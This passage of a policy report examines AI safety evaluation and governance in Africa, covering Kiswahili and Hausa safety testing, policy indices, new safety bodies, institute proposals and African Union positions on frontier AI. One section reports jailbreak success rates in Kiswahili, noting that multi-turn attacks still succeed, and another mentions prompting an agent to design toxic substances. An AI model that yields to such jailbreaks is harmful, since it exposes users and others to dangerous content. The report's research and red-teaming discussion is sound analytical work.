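Some members have also published their own advice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* addresses one of the questions from San Diego and recommends that evaluators give readers enough information to understand and trust the results. The series also includes posts from the EU, France and Singapore. Kenya is not listed as a contributor, although its experience with AI judges would have been a good subject.

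### Beyond Kiswahili

Kiswahili is one of Africa's most widely spoken languages, but results in it cannot be assumed to hold for the others. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 collections of safety data in Kiswahili, Hausa and French. One project had used the same process to translate policy documents into Kiswahili and Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. On the project's own quality scale, where the minimum acceptable score was 70, the Kiswahili documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4. Researchers outside the network have covered far more African languages. AfroBench, a set of tests by the African research community Masakhane, includes 64, according to Adan and colleagues, though it measures ability more than safety.

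The network has also tested only some of the possible harms in Kiswahili. Onuoha and colleagues warn against concluding from the agent test that "Kiswahili safety has been evaluated", because the test covered fraud and data leaks, which are separate from hate speech, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Kiswahili or Hausa, and nothing on self-harm in Hausa even in translation. People often discuss these subjects indirectly, so a translated prompt may miss the words a distressed teenager would use.

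Whether an attack succeeds also depends on its form. Onuoha and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Kiswahili. By 2026 developers had largely blocked attacks that used a single translated message, but attacks spread over a conversation still succeeded between 42% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. The network's language test used single prompts, so it did not cover attacks of this second kind.

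The results are also ageing, since Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were far behind the best models by late 2026. The tests are still useful as examples of method, but their scores should not guide decisions about current systems.

These scores also do not measure harm to actual users. The agents worked with simulated tools, so nobody lost money or private information, and some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. The testers chose difficult tasks, and most people do not ask an agent to commit fraud, so a 20% pass rate does not mean that 80% of Kenyan users will come to harm. A model could also pass every task and still give a farmer bad advice about crops, which the tests did not cover. Finding out how often people are harmed would take complaints, incident reports and studies of users.

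## Surveys of AI safety policy in African countries

Kenya's small evaluation team is unusual in Africa. Researchers looked for published work on AI safety in 41 African countries and found it in only 11 (26.8%). Their evidence ends in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. African governments have done more since then, and Eswatini launched a centre for AI safety and standards in October 2026. However, no African government appears to run its own tests of frontier models.

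### The authors and their map of risks

The 26.8% figure appeared in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 white paper by 25 authors from 14 institutions. Seven authors, including Samuel Segun, who led the work, were at the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa. Most of the others were at universities and research groups in Africa and Europe. One worked for Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries.

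The paper sorts AI risks into the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Malicious use means deliberate harm, such as the altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. Malfunction means technical failure, including bias and unreliable answers. Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society, and the paper discusses call-centre jobs, data centres' water use, and electronic waste.

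This map is a review of news reports and academic papers. It shows that certain harms have happened or could happen in Africa, but not how common they are. Some of the examples have little to do with AI, such as the Nigerian government's attempt to get access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts.

The paper also gives less space to the dangers that safety institutes mainly test for. It has no separate heading for biological or chemical weapons. "Loss of control" appears in one heading, but the text below it is about autonomous weapons and armed groups that might seize or misuse military AI, rather than a model that escapes its operators. Some African researchers do work on these dangers. At a webinar about the paper in September 2025, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described prompting an AI agent to design toxic substances, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives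 are missing from AI safety*.

### What the 26.8% figure counts

The number comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the same think tank published in 2024. 160 researchers collected evidence in 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. They covered 19 areas, including "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". In each area they looked for government frameworks (such as laws and strategies), government actions, and activity by non-state actors such as universities and campaign groups.

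Segun and colleagues counted a country if the researchers had found evidence under at least one of these headings. Eleven of the 41 African countries in the sample met this criterion.

That is a low bar, since a country could pass because of a university project even if its government had done nothing. The survey's claim that 26.8% of "states" showed "concrete activity" is therefore too generous. Kenya was the only country with evidence under all three headings, and its framework was a passage in the government's Digital Masterplan about what a future AI strategy should do. For Ghana, the survey cites a minister's announcement that the government was working on a policy.

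The subject is also much broader than frontier AI. A rule requiring a welfare agency's software to be accurate would presumably count, although it has nothing to do with whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. The figure therefore cannot show how many African governments can test advanced models, and in 2023 probably none could.

In other respects 26.8% may be too low, because the researchers may have missed work that ministries did not publish. The sample also left out 13 of Africa's 54 UN members. The share for the whole continent would be 20% if none of those 13 had any activity and 44% if all of them did. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since a country with an active AI policy is easier to include in such a study. In a sample of 41 countries, counting one more as active raises the result by 2.4 percentage points.

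### The 2026 edition of the index

The think tank released a second edition in July 2026, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. It covers 135 countries, 39 of them African. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives Africa an average score of 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region, compared with a world average of 35. Six African countries scored above the world average: Nigeria (45.93), Egypt, Kenya (39.53), Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

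Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria had recently adopted new AI safety measures, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). If none of the five had worked on AI safety before, the original count would rise from 11 countries to 16, or 39% of the first sample. The increase is probably smaller, because Segun and colleagues had already named Morocco among the countries working on AI safety.

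That is only a rough estimate, since the two editions are hard to compare. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) explains that the organisers changed the measurement framework after consulting regional experts. They replaced the old headings with AI policy, civil society engagement and "enabling conditions", and made safety part of a wider group of indicators called "Trust and Safety". Nigeria climbed 42 places to 38th in the world, according to 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index*. Nigerian policy may well have improved, but some of that jump could come from the new method.

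The researchers recorded 170 cases in which an African country had a framework for one of the index's topics, but only 21% of these frameworks were legally enforceable. The rest were mostly strategies, guidance or drafts. Le360 reports that about 79.5% of the African indicators had no framework.

A country with a high score and good policies on paper can still use AI unsafely, for example by buying intrusive surveillance software. The researchers documented cases of AI with "unacceptable" risks in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, and Kenya and Ghana are among Africa's top four.

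The index and the white paper should count as one source, because the same think tank produced the index and led the paper. The think tank now also helps run a research centre on AI safety, and Canada and Britain fund both the index and the centre. An organisation that wants more money for African safety research has some interest in showing how little exists. This does not make the data wrong, and the think tank planned to publish its evidence for others to check.

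### African safety bodies founded since 2025

Segun and colleagues found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. The nearest equivalents were teams that respond to cyberattacks. Kenya was already a partial exception because it had an evaluation team. Several other bodies have appeared since.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town in 2025. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes it as a multidisciplinary laboratory with support from IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry. Its two leaders, Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, both co-authored the white paper.

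The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security mainly does research and training. Its *About the Hub* lists plans for a university course in technical AI safety and workshops on red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also lists research opportunities for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. People trained there could later staff a government institute. But the hub has no government mandate, and one of its largest current projects is about AI-related harm to women and girls, not the abilities of frontier models.

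Namibia opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute, run by the country's research commission, on 23 September 2026. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the institute's structure follows the findings of a national assessment. The institute appears to be a general AI body rather than a safety institute, though it may do some safety work.

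Eswatini's centre is closer to an AI safety institute. The Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa launched the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The authority provides leadership and experience with standards, while AICE Africa provides technical skills and training. They want to assess AI systems against international standards and local conditions, including African languages, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

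The testing laboratory is still only a proposal. The centre will first reorganise the standards authority's own work, partly with a new AI platform for certification and inspection. Training for auditors and regulators will follow. The partners may later certify other organisations' AI systems, but only once they have reliable test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. They also plan a regional summit in July 2027.

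The two standards they have chosen would not make the centre a tester of frontier models either. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. An auditor could use them to check whether a bank has assigned responsibility for its loan software and keeps records of failures, but the bank could pass while using a model that gives dangerous answers in siSwati, one of Eswatini's official languages.

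Neither Eswatini nor Namibia has signed any of the four summit texts, so signatures are a poor guide to which African governments are building domestic institutions.

The 2025 finding needs only a small correction. Africa now has a university centre for AI safety, a government standards centre that plans to test AI, and a Kenyan team with some evaluation experience. It still seems to have no public institute with its own laboratory and a record of testing advanced models, although a small unit inside a ministry or security agency could easily have gone unnoticed.

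### Four proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues propose filling this gap with a dedicated institute that would serve the whole continent. At the September 2025 webinar, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, called for a "transnationally oriented" institute.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposes that the Africa AI Council first convene a temporary group of experts and then set up a permanent task force. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the council, which was endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) instead favors a regional institute that works through the African Union.

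| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would test | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues | A new institute; no operator named | Models developed in Africa, and frontier models if it can get enough computing power | Companies and non-profit organisations |
| Timcke, in Research ICT Africa | A new transnational institute; no operator named | Not specified | Not specified |
| Wiaterek and colleagues | A task force set up by the Africa AI Council, possibly at an existing research centre | Models in use in Africa, against safety standards | Not specified |
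| Orembo | A regional institute working through the AU | Imported systems, in African languages and settings | Not specified |

These four opinions are not independent, because Timcke, Wiaterek and Abungu all co-wrote the white paper and Orembo works at the same organisation as Timcke. Their agreement shows that a fairly small group of specialists has settled on a regional approach, but it is much weaker evidence of what African governments want.

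The main argument for working regionally is that expertise is scarce. Orembo thinks building a sophisticated testing institute in each of Africa's 54 countries would be unrealistic. Wiaterek and colleagues add that a regional team could start sooner, because other plans for national AI governance take a year or two, or longer. The team could help countries set up their own units and later become a forum for those units to share what they have learned.

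An institute hosted by the AU would be connected to all 55 member states, but their governments would probably have to agree on its mandate and location. The Africa AI Council might move faster, but Smart Africa has only 40 member countries. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the council to concentrate on economic growth and avoid heavy regulation. A safety team there could find it awkward to criticise a product the council was promoting.

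They suggest that existing research centres, including the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute, could host the task force. This would save time and give the testers some independence from governments. They also want the first expert group to represent the council in international forums, partly to end what they call Africa's "exclusion" from the network of safety institutes. However, Kenya had been a member of the network for almost six months when they wrote this. The expert group would also need a mandate from African governments to speak for the continent.

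Orembo has the most useful idea of what to test because it includes imported models, which African hospitals, banks and ministries mostly use. An institute that tested only local models would miss most of the systems that affect people. Orembo is mainly concerned with deployment risk, which often depends on local languages and services that foreign testers do not know. Orembo also wants a formal role for civil society groups, because they tend to hear about harm from deployed systems before officials do.

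Segun and colleagues would include frontier models as well, but they recognise that this takes computing power. They cite estimates that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. A small team could still test a released chatbot in Hausa through an ordinary paid account, but it would need much more computing power to run a large open-weight model itself.

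All four proposals are weakest on funding. Only Segun and colleagues indicate who might pay, and they do not give an amount. A typical safety institute had a budget of about $10 million in 2024. If the AU's members split that equally, each would pay roughly $180,000, which most governments could afford if they considered it a priority. If they do not agree to share the cost, the most likely funders are foreign governments, foundations and technology companies, with the same risk of conflicts of interest as in Kenyan AI research.

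### What a policy survey misses

Researchers who survey policy look for documents and other public evidence, so they find strategies more easily than technical work. A count of frameworks would leave out Kenya's work on the joint tests, for example, although that work is better evidence of capacity than a paragraph in a national plan. Researchers would also miss any studies of AI-enabled attacks that security agencies may be doing in secret. They can also overstate what a government has done if they assume it has carried out a published plan.

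The 2026 index partly deals with this problem by recording implementation separately. Researchers found signs of implementation for about 66% of African frameworks on labour and skills, but for only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. A possible reason is that running a training course is easier than checking whether a ministry's software treats people fairly.

Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) gives some reasons for the gap. Few African governments have a multi-year AI budget, and most rely on donors or on general technology funds that officials can easily spend on something else. Most strategies have no indicators of progress. Thirty-five countries have data protection laws, but few have regulators who can audit an algorithm.

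South Africa shows how quickly a survey's findings can go out of date. Segun and colleagues credited the country with "important strides" for its 2024 policy framework, which had a provisional section on safety and security. Its later draft AI policy collapsed, and the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from communications minister Solly Malatsi's explanation. By August 2026 South Africa was missing from the World Bank's list of economies with a national AI strategy (McLeod, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report*). The cabinet is due to receive a new draft by March 2027, and the public will be able to comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*).

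A survey of testing capacity would need different questions, such as how many people each government pays to evaluate AI systems, which systems they have tested in the past year, and whether any result led an agency to change or cancel a purchase.

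## What the African Union has signed and said

The AU does not appear to have published a collective position on frontier AI. Under its continental strategy, the AU Commission is meant to coordinate Africa's part in global debates on AI, and in April 2026 the Commission was still working on a common position on AI, peace and security. In Kigali in April 2025, 52 African governments signed a joint declaration on AI, which is mostly about skills, data, computing power and money.

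### Risk in the Continental AI Strategy

The idea of a common African position predates the summits. In 2019, an AU committee on communications and digital technology asked for a working group to study "the creation of a common African stance on AI", according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The committee approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the full text in Accra in July 2024. Because these ministers adopted it, the strategy is better evidence of what African governments accept than anything the AU Commission signs alone.

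The drafters put the main risks under four headings: environmental damage, "system-level" risks (bias and loss of privacy), "structural" risks (including job losses and unequal access to AI), and risks to African values (including election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge). Most of these are deployment risks. The list does not include biological and chemical weapons or an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

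A separate chapter on safety and security defines a safe and secure system as one that unauthorised people cannot get into, that leaks no data, and whose operators quickly find and contain any breach. This definition covers only computer security, so a well-protected chatbot would meet it even if it told a paying customer how to make a nerve agent.

The chapter lists a broader set of threats, including cyberattacks, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, fake media that erode trust in government, and physical danger as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems. It cites an annex to the discussion paper that Britain published for the Bletchley summit, so AU officials had read at least some of the British material on frontier AI. The British paper also covered loss of control, which the chapter's list does not include.

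The most severe danger they explain in any detail is military. A complex AI system might wrongly predict an attack, leading one side to raise its readiness. The other side would see this and do the same, and each step would make the false prediction look more accurate. They also note that African countries have had little part in international talks on military AI.

The strategy's main safety proposals are an annual conference, an expert group on peace and security, and a centre of excellence to analyse risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. Such a centre could be useful, but it would study risks, and the strategy does not mention testing models before release.

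Another proposal, for an independent regional ethics board, comes closer to overseeing frontier developers. The board would review applications from research groups that plan to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. The proposal does not specify who would have to apply. The AU could not force a company in California to apply, and no African company was building frontier models.

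### A mandate to coordinate

The strategy mentions extreme risks in its section on diplomacy, where it recommends that the Commission "coordinate and lead Africa's participation" in international talks and in debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". An existential risk is usually one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The strategy does not define the phrase, and nothing in its list of main risks corresponds to it.

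Ministers approved the wording of this recommendation, so a Commission official who wanted to organise African governments around frontier AI could cite it and begin without a new decision.

However, leading Africa's participation is a weaker power than negotiating for Africa, which requires an agreed position and a mandate, such as those on UN Security Council reform. For AI, the African Union planned to develop common positions later. The Commission would oversee a "high-level coordination mechanism" of member states, regional economic communities and AU bodies, and hold workshops "to build Africa common positions prior to major global events". The strategy contains no common position and names no negotiator.

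The AI summits do not seem to have been the strategy's main focus. It names 12 organisations and groups in which governments discuss AI, including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The list, which is not meant to be complete, omits the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The Seoul summit took place only two months before ministers adopted the strategy.

The timetable is also slow compared with the summits. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance bodies, raising money and helping countries write national strategies. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028. If the AU keeps to this schedule, the Geneva summit in June 2027 will fall in the review year.

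*Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) treats the strategy as an example of how African states could set out shared priorities and coordinate before the final stages of international negotiations. That is a fair reading of its purpose, and the timing matters. EU governments approved the Paris statement four days before the summit opened, so an African workshop held that week would have come too late to change much.

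### The Commission at Paris and New Delhi

The Commission was not on the participant lists for Bletchley or Seoul. In Paris, Commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid, who had overseen the drafting of the strategy, spoke mostly about development. According to the African Union, she called for investment in high-performance computing and skilled people, and for data to flow freely with protection for privacy and security. She warned that badly designed systems "can perpetuate existing inequalities", and described preserving African languages and traditions as "a crucial ethical issue".

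The AU's press release does not mention cyberweapons, biological weapons or loss of control. It also omits that the Commission had signed the summit statement. Abou-Zeid may have raised other subjects in Paris, but the release shows which ones the AU wanted to publicise.

By signing, the Commission, the AU's secretariat, supported the general aims of a voluntary statement but did not agree to test models or set limits on them. At least 46 of the AU's 55 member states had not signed the statement themselves.

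A year later the Commission was not on the New Delhi list. The list includes the EU and a UN agency, so being an organisation did not rule it out. Neither the AU nor India appears to have publicly explained the Commission's absence.

AU heads of state held their annual Assembly in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit. The timing might have kept senior officials from travelling, but it would not explain a missing endorsement, because India's list of endorsers apparently kept growing after the summit closed. In April, ministers on the AU's Peace and Security Council issued a communiqué listing recent events on AI, which included meetings in Addis Ababa and Algiers but none of the four summits.

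### The Kigali declaration

African governments gave much broader support to their own text, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which they signed on 4 April 2025 at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Rwanda. The copy in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 54 signatories: 52 states, the AU and the Smart Africa alliance. The only AU members missing are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

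The declaration has seven groups of commitments.

| Area | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI courses at all levels, stronger PhD programmes, a scientific panel of African experts |
| Data | Shared open datasets and open models, common standards for privacy and security |
| Computing | Computing power under African control in every region, affordable access for universities and start-ups |
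| Market | Regional centres to support new companies, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI |
| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund |
| Governance | National policies in line with the AU strategy, shared policy tools, rules for moving data across borders |
| Institutions | The Africa AI Council |

The fund would be 150 times the size of the initial investment in Current AI, the partnership launched in Paris. The money is supposed to come from public, private and philanthropic sources, but the signatories did not name any contributors or pledge individual amounts. A year later, the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to speed up the creation of an "African Fund for AI", which may or may not be the same fund.

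Safety is a small part of the declaration. The signatories want safeguards "to prevent harm" and protect privacy, ethics and transparency. They also want the scientific panel to study both the risks and the opportunities of AI in Africa, and the fund to support a "safe, inclusive, and competitive" AI economy. The declaration contains no plan to test advanced models and does not mention weapons or loss of control.

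The preamble has regard to "the foundational outcomes established at the AI Summits" in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, so 52 African states have put their names to a document that treats the summits as important. Only three of them had signed the texts from Bletchley and Seoul. The mention does not make the other 49 supporters of the Bletchley Declaration, because "having regard to" a text is a standard diplomatic phrase that does not amount to agreeing with it.

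### Agreement on development

The Kigali declaration is strong evidence that African governments can agree on AI despite their divisions. The countries behind it include rivals, very poor states and several of the continent's largest economies. They agreed even though some of the commitments could have drawbacks for them. For example, a government that favours African suppliers may pay more for a worse product, and one that lets data cross its borders gives up some control.

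The signatures on the Africa Declaration, like those on the summit texts, do not show how closely each government had considered what it signed. The declaration describes its signatories as "ministers and officials, duly authorized", while Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration* (2025) calls them delegates.

Six of the declaration's seven areas are about building, financing or governing an African AI economy, and the seventh sets up a council to advise on it. This fits the idea that African governments agree mainly on development, data and infrastructure.

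India's declaration in New Delhi was also about access, skills and the use of AI in public services, but only 11 of the 52 Kigali signatories endorsed it. Tanzania, the twelfth African country on India's list, had not signed in Kigali. A shared interest in development was therefore not enough to bring most of them to endorse a summit text, and the content of a text evidently matters less than one might expect from Kigali alone.

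Nobody appears to have put a text about severe risks to all African governments and had it rejected. The Kigali signatories left the subject out, which could mean that they disagreed about it, thought it unimportant or never discussed it. Kenya and South Africa, at least, probably did not object to the subject, since both later supported the leaders' call for control of frontier models.

### The Africa AI Council

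Smart Africa launched the Africa AI Council for the first time in February 2025, according to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025). The Kigali signatories endorsed the council two months later. In November, Smart Africa's board formally established it and named its 15 members, according to a press release on allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

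President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs the board, which includes 42 African heads of state, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency) and representatives of companies and donors. The Kigali declaration places the council under a Smart Africa steering committee that the AU Commission and the ITU co-chair. The Commission therefore helps direct the council, but the council is not an AU body and the AU does not control it.

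Seven of the members are ministers from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. They include Bosun Tijani and Paula Ingabire, who represented Nigeria and Rwanda at Bletchley, and William Kabogo, who helped lead Kenya's delegation in Paris. African governments could reasonably start with this group if they wanted a few people with summit experience to prepare a common position.

The other eight members were chosen from outside government, after a call for nominations that drew more than 400 applications. They are executives from Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange and the AI company InstaDeep; the Gates Foundation's director for Africa; the head of a centre for African languages; a professor of data science at the University of Pretoria; and the editor of a Tunisian technology publication. Google and Microsoft sell advanced AI systems in Africa, so their executives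 would have a conflict of interest if the council advised governments on how strictly to test such systems.

The council's six themes are infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance. Safety is not among them, but work on frontier AI could fit under governance, which iAfrica told applicants covers regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics. Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the council to set up a safety group. The council's official task is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations". The Kigali signatories also expected it to help shape "Africa's position within the global AI economy", meaning the continent's standing in the market, but they did not authorise it to negotiate for them.

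The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which appeared in October 2026, is separate from Smart Africa's older, similarly named council. According to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, it will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership, and the risks of AI to democracy and inclusion. Njaaga also links it to an organisation called the Samawati Collective. *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) connects its work with Kenya's 2027 election. Smart Africa's council is meant to help build an AI economy, while the new one examines how AI policies affect citizens. The new council deals mainly with deployment risks, and advising governments does not make it their representative at a summit.

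### The unfinished common position

The AU's most direct work on a collective position comes from its Peace and Security Council, a group of 15 member states that deals with conflicts. The council held its first meeting on AI in June 2024, and the tone was hopeful. UNOAU's *AUPSC Communiqué*, a summary by the UN's office to the AU, quotes members on AI's potential to "revolutionise societies".

The meeting led to an advisory group with a four-year term. Its members come from Africa's regions, AU departments, the UN and think tanks, and they are supposed to report every six months, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*. The topics they cover include early warning of conflicts, cybersecurity, misinformation and the ethical use of AI by armed forces.

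Ministers discussed AI at the council in March 2025 and April 2026. ENA's *AU Highlights AI’s Transformative Potential for Peace, Security and Governance* (2025) reported that at the first meeting, AU Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf called for active measures to use AI for Africa's benefit.

At the second meeting, in the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026), the ministers asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of a study and a Common African Position on AI and its effects on peace, security, democracy and development. The position was therefore still unfinished more than six years after the AU committee first asked for work on a common stance. The ministers also called for "coordinated positions" in international talks and for a network of national AI centres that would help Africa speak with "a common and influential African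 voice", which suggests they did not think Africa already had one.

The AU has agreed a common position on a related subject, how international law applies in cyberspace. The African Union Peace and Security Council recalled this Common African Position in its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* (2024), when it first discussed AI. Like AI, the subject is technical and affects national security and relations with much stronger powers. African governments can evidently agree on such matters when they have a specific text to work on.

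In April 2026, ministers named cybercrime, disinformation, invasion of privacy, violence that technology makes easier, and the use of AI as a weapon as risks. Some of these overlap with frontier risk, since a more capable model could be more useful to a hacker. The ministers also supported "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person must make the real decision to use force. This is different from keeping control of an AI system that deceives its developers. Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, proposed African systems for early warning and rapid response, but mainly for manipulated information, according to APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*.

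The ministers called for industrial policies that support technology transfer and the disclosure of source code, which could affect frontier developers. Their aim was to help African countries catch up. A safety tester would learn fairly little from source code alone, and more from access to the trained model.

They also told the Commission to "explore" setting up an African centre of excellence on AI. Under the strategy's timetable, the AU should have been choosing its centres of excellence in 2025 and 2026, so this part of the plan seems to have been running late.

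In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) of Amani Africa, a research group that follows the AU, see the April meeting as the start of a more realistic approach. They think the council should pay more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, jobs, human rights and the environmental impact of data centres. They also warn that separate AI initiatives across the AU could produce conflicting policies. But they do not ask the council to take a position on testing frontier models or on loss of control, which suggests that these subjects get little attention in the debate around the council.

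In February 2026 the AU Assembly made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, called this a sign of strong political momentum, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*. In their communiqué, the ministers supported Abiy's efforts but did not mention any authority to negotiate. Ethiopia also endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, but was not among the first governments to sign the leaders' call on frontier models in September.

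## Explanations for the lack of a common African position

No African government appears to have explained publicly why the continent has no common position on frontier AI. Officials and researchers have offered five main explanations: the hosts' guest lists, the summits' agenda, a shortage of testing capacity, the lack of anything to bargain for or anyone to do the bargaining, and a preference for the United Nations. The best-supported explanation is that the African Union had no finished position and nobody with a mandate to present one. This explanation is incomplete, because African governments could have agreed on a position and given someone the mandate.

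Most of the conditions behind these explanations are well documented. There is much less evidence that they caused the lack of a common position.

| Explanation | Documented | Plausible but not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts chose the guests | Three African governments were at Bletchley, and the AU Commission was not on the list | African governments would have acted together if Britain had invited the AU |
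| The agenda favoured model risk | Bletchley concentrated on frontier models | This kept African governments away |
| Testing needs scarce resources | Kenya is the network's only African member | Governments without testers cannot agree on a policy |
| There was little to bargain for and no mandate | The texts are voluntary, and the AU's position was unfinished in April 2026 | Governments thought a common position was not worth the effort |
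| African states prefer the UN | Developing countries have jointly called the UN the most legitimate forum | African governments held back from the summits for this reason |

### The hosts' choice of guests

Britain planned for about 100 people at Bletchley, and only three African governments took part. A host that invites governments individually gets separate replies, and the governments left out have little reason to help write a common position. The British organisers invited the European Commission, so they had no general objection to regional bodies. Their reasons for choosing particular guests do not seem to be public.

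Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, has made the most forceful complaint about exclusion. He spoke in New Delhi in February 2026 at the launch of a research network on trustworthy AI, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Thigo said that the global South "has always been excluded from this conversation", and cited Kenya's position as its only member in the international network of safety institutes. (Singapore is also a member and belongs to the main UN bloc of developing countries, but it is much richer than most of them.)

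Thigo called the problem structural and described four gaps. Developing countries lack people trained in red-teaming, and their researchers lack computing power. Tests often do not suit local languages and cultures. A handful of institutions write the benchmarks used to compare models, and so decide which harms count. Thigo wanted the new network to have regional branches, run a yearly red-teaming exercise and publish a safety report for the global South.

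His account is useful evidence of how a well-placed African official sees the system, but he was speaking for the only African government that had joined the network, at an event held to promote a remedy. He also said that the "global north" of AI consisted of two countries and a few companies, which would also exclude most of Europe.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) makes a similar argument about who writes the texts. It finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from the "Global Majority", its term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. It argues that inclusion should mean helping to start an agreement, rather than attending on the sidelines or signing a finished draft. The Paris statement supports this point, because it was probably almost final before the summit opened.

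The pattern extends beyond the summits. Okolo and Raji name five Latin American countries that helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but no African ones. None of the five had signed the convention by July 2025, however, so helping to draft a treaty does not guarantee that a government will sign it.

Guest lists explain the lack of a common African position at Bletchley better than at the later summits. The summits in France and India didn't produce one either, though both sought wide participation. France gathered participants from more than 100 countries, and the AU Commission attended and signed the summit statement. India wanted a large turnout from the global South.

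Exclusion can also unite governments. African states have no permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and their common position on reforming the council centres on that exclusion. Being left out of Bletchley could have united them in the same way.

### Model risk and deployment risk

A second explanation is that the summits concentrated on model risk, when deployment risk matters more for Africa. Model risk comes from what a model is capable of, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, and a tester in London can investigate it. Deployment risk depends on where and how the model is used. If a clinic in Malawi uses a chatbot to advise pregnant women, for example, the chatbot may misunderstand them.

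At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of how such a chatbot could fail. The local expression for a woman's waters breaking translates literally as "I have thrown away water". A system designed around English could miss the emergency, even if the model had passed every test for dangerous abilities.

Orembo uses this distinction to argue that the global safety agenda overlooks African harms. The argument has five premises:

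1. **International safety work mainly measures what models can do.** This was a fair description of Bletchley, but it is less accurate now. The network's joint tests covered privacy and fraud in Kiswahili, and companies at New Delhi promised to strengthen testing in under-represented languages.
2. **Many harms in Africa come from deployment.** Orembo's examples include credit scores that exclude informal workers, digital identity schemes that people cannot refuse, and welfare software that offers no appeal. These are realistic cases, but they do not show how common such harms are.
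3. **A model can pass frontier tests and still be unsafe somewhere else.** This is the strongest premise. Orembo reports that a UN scientific panel found machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Even a test in the right language may not be enough. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub pointed out that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak Kiswahili very differently.
4. **Common safeguards assume strong institutions.** A company's transparency report protects people only if a court, regulator or newspaper can act on it. Where these are weak, publishing the same report may change nothing.
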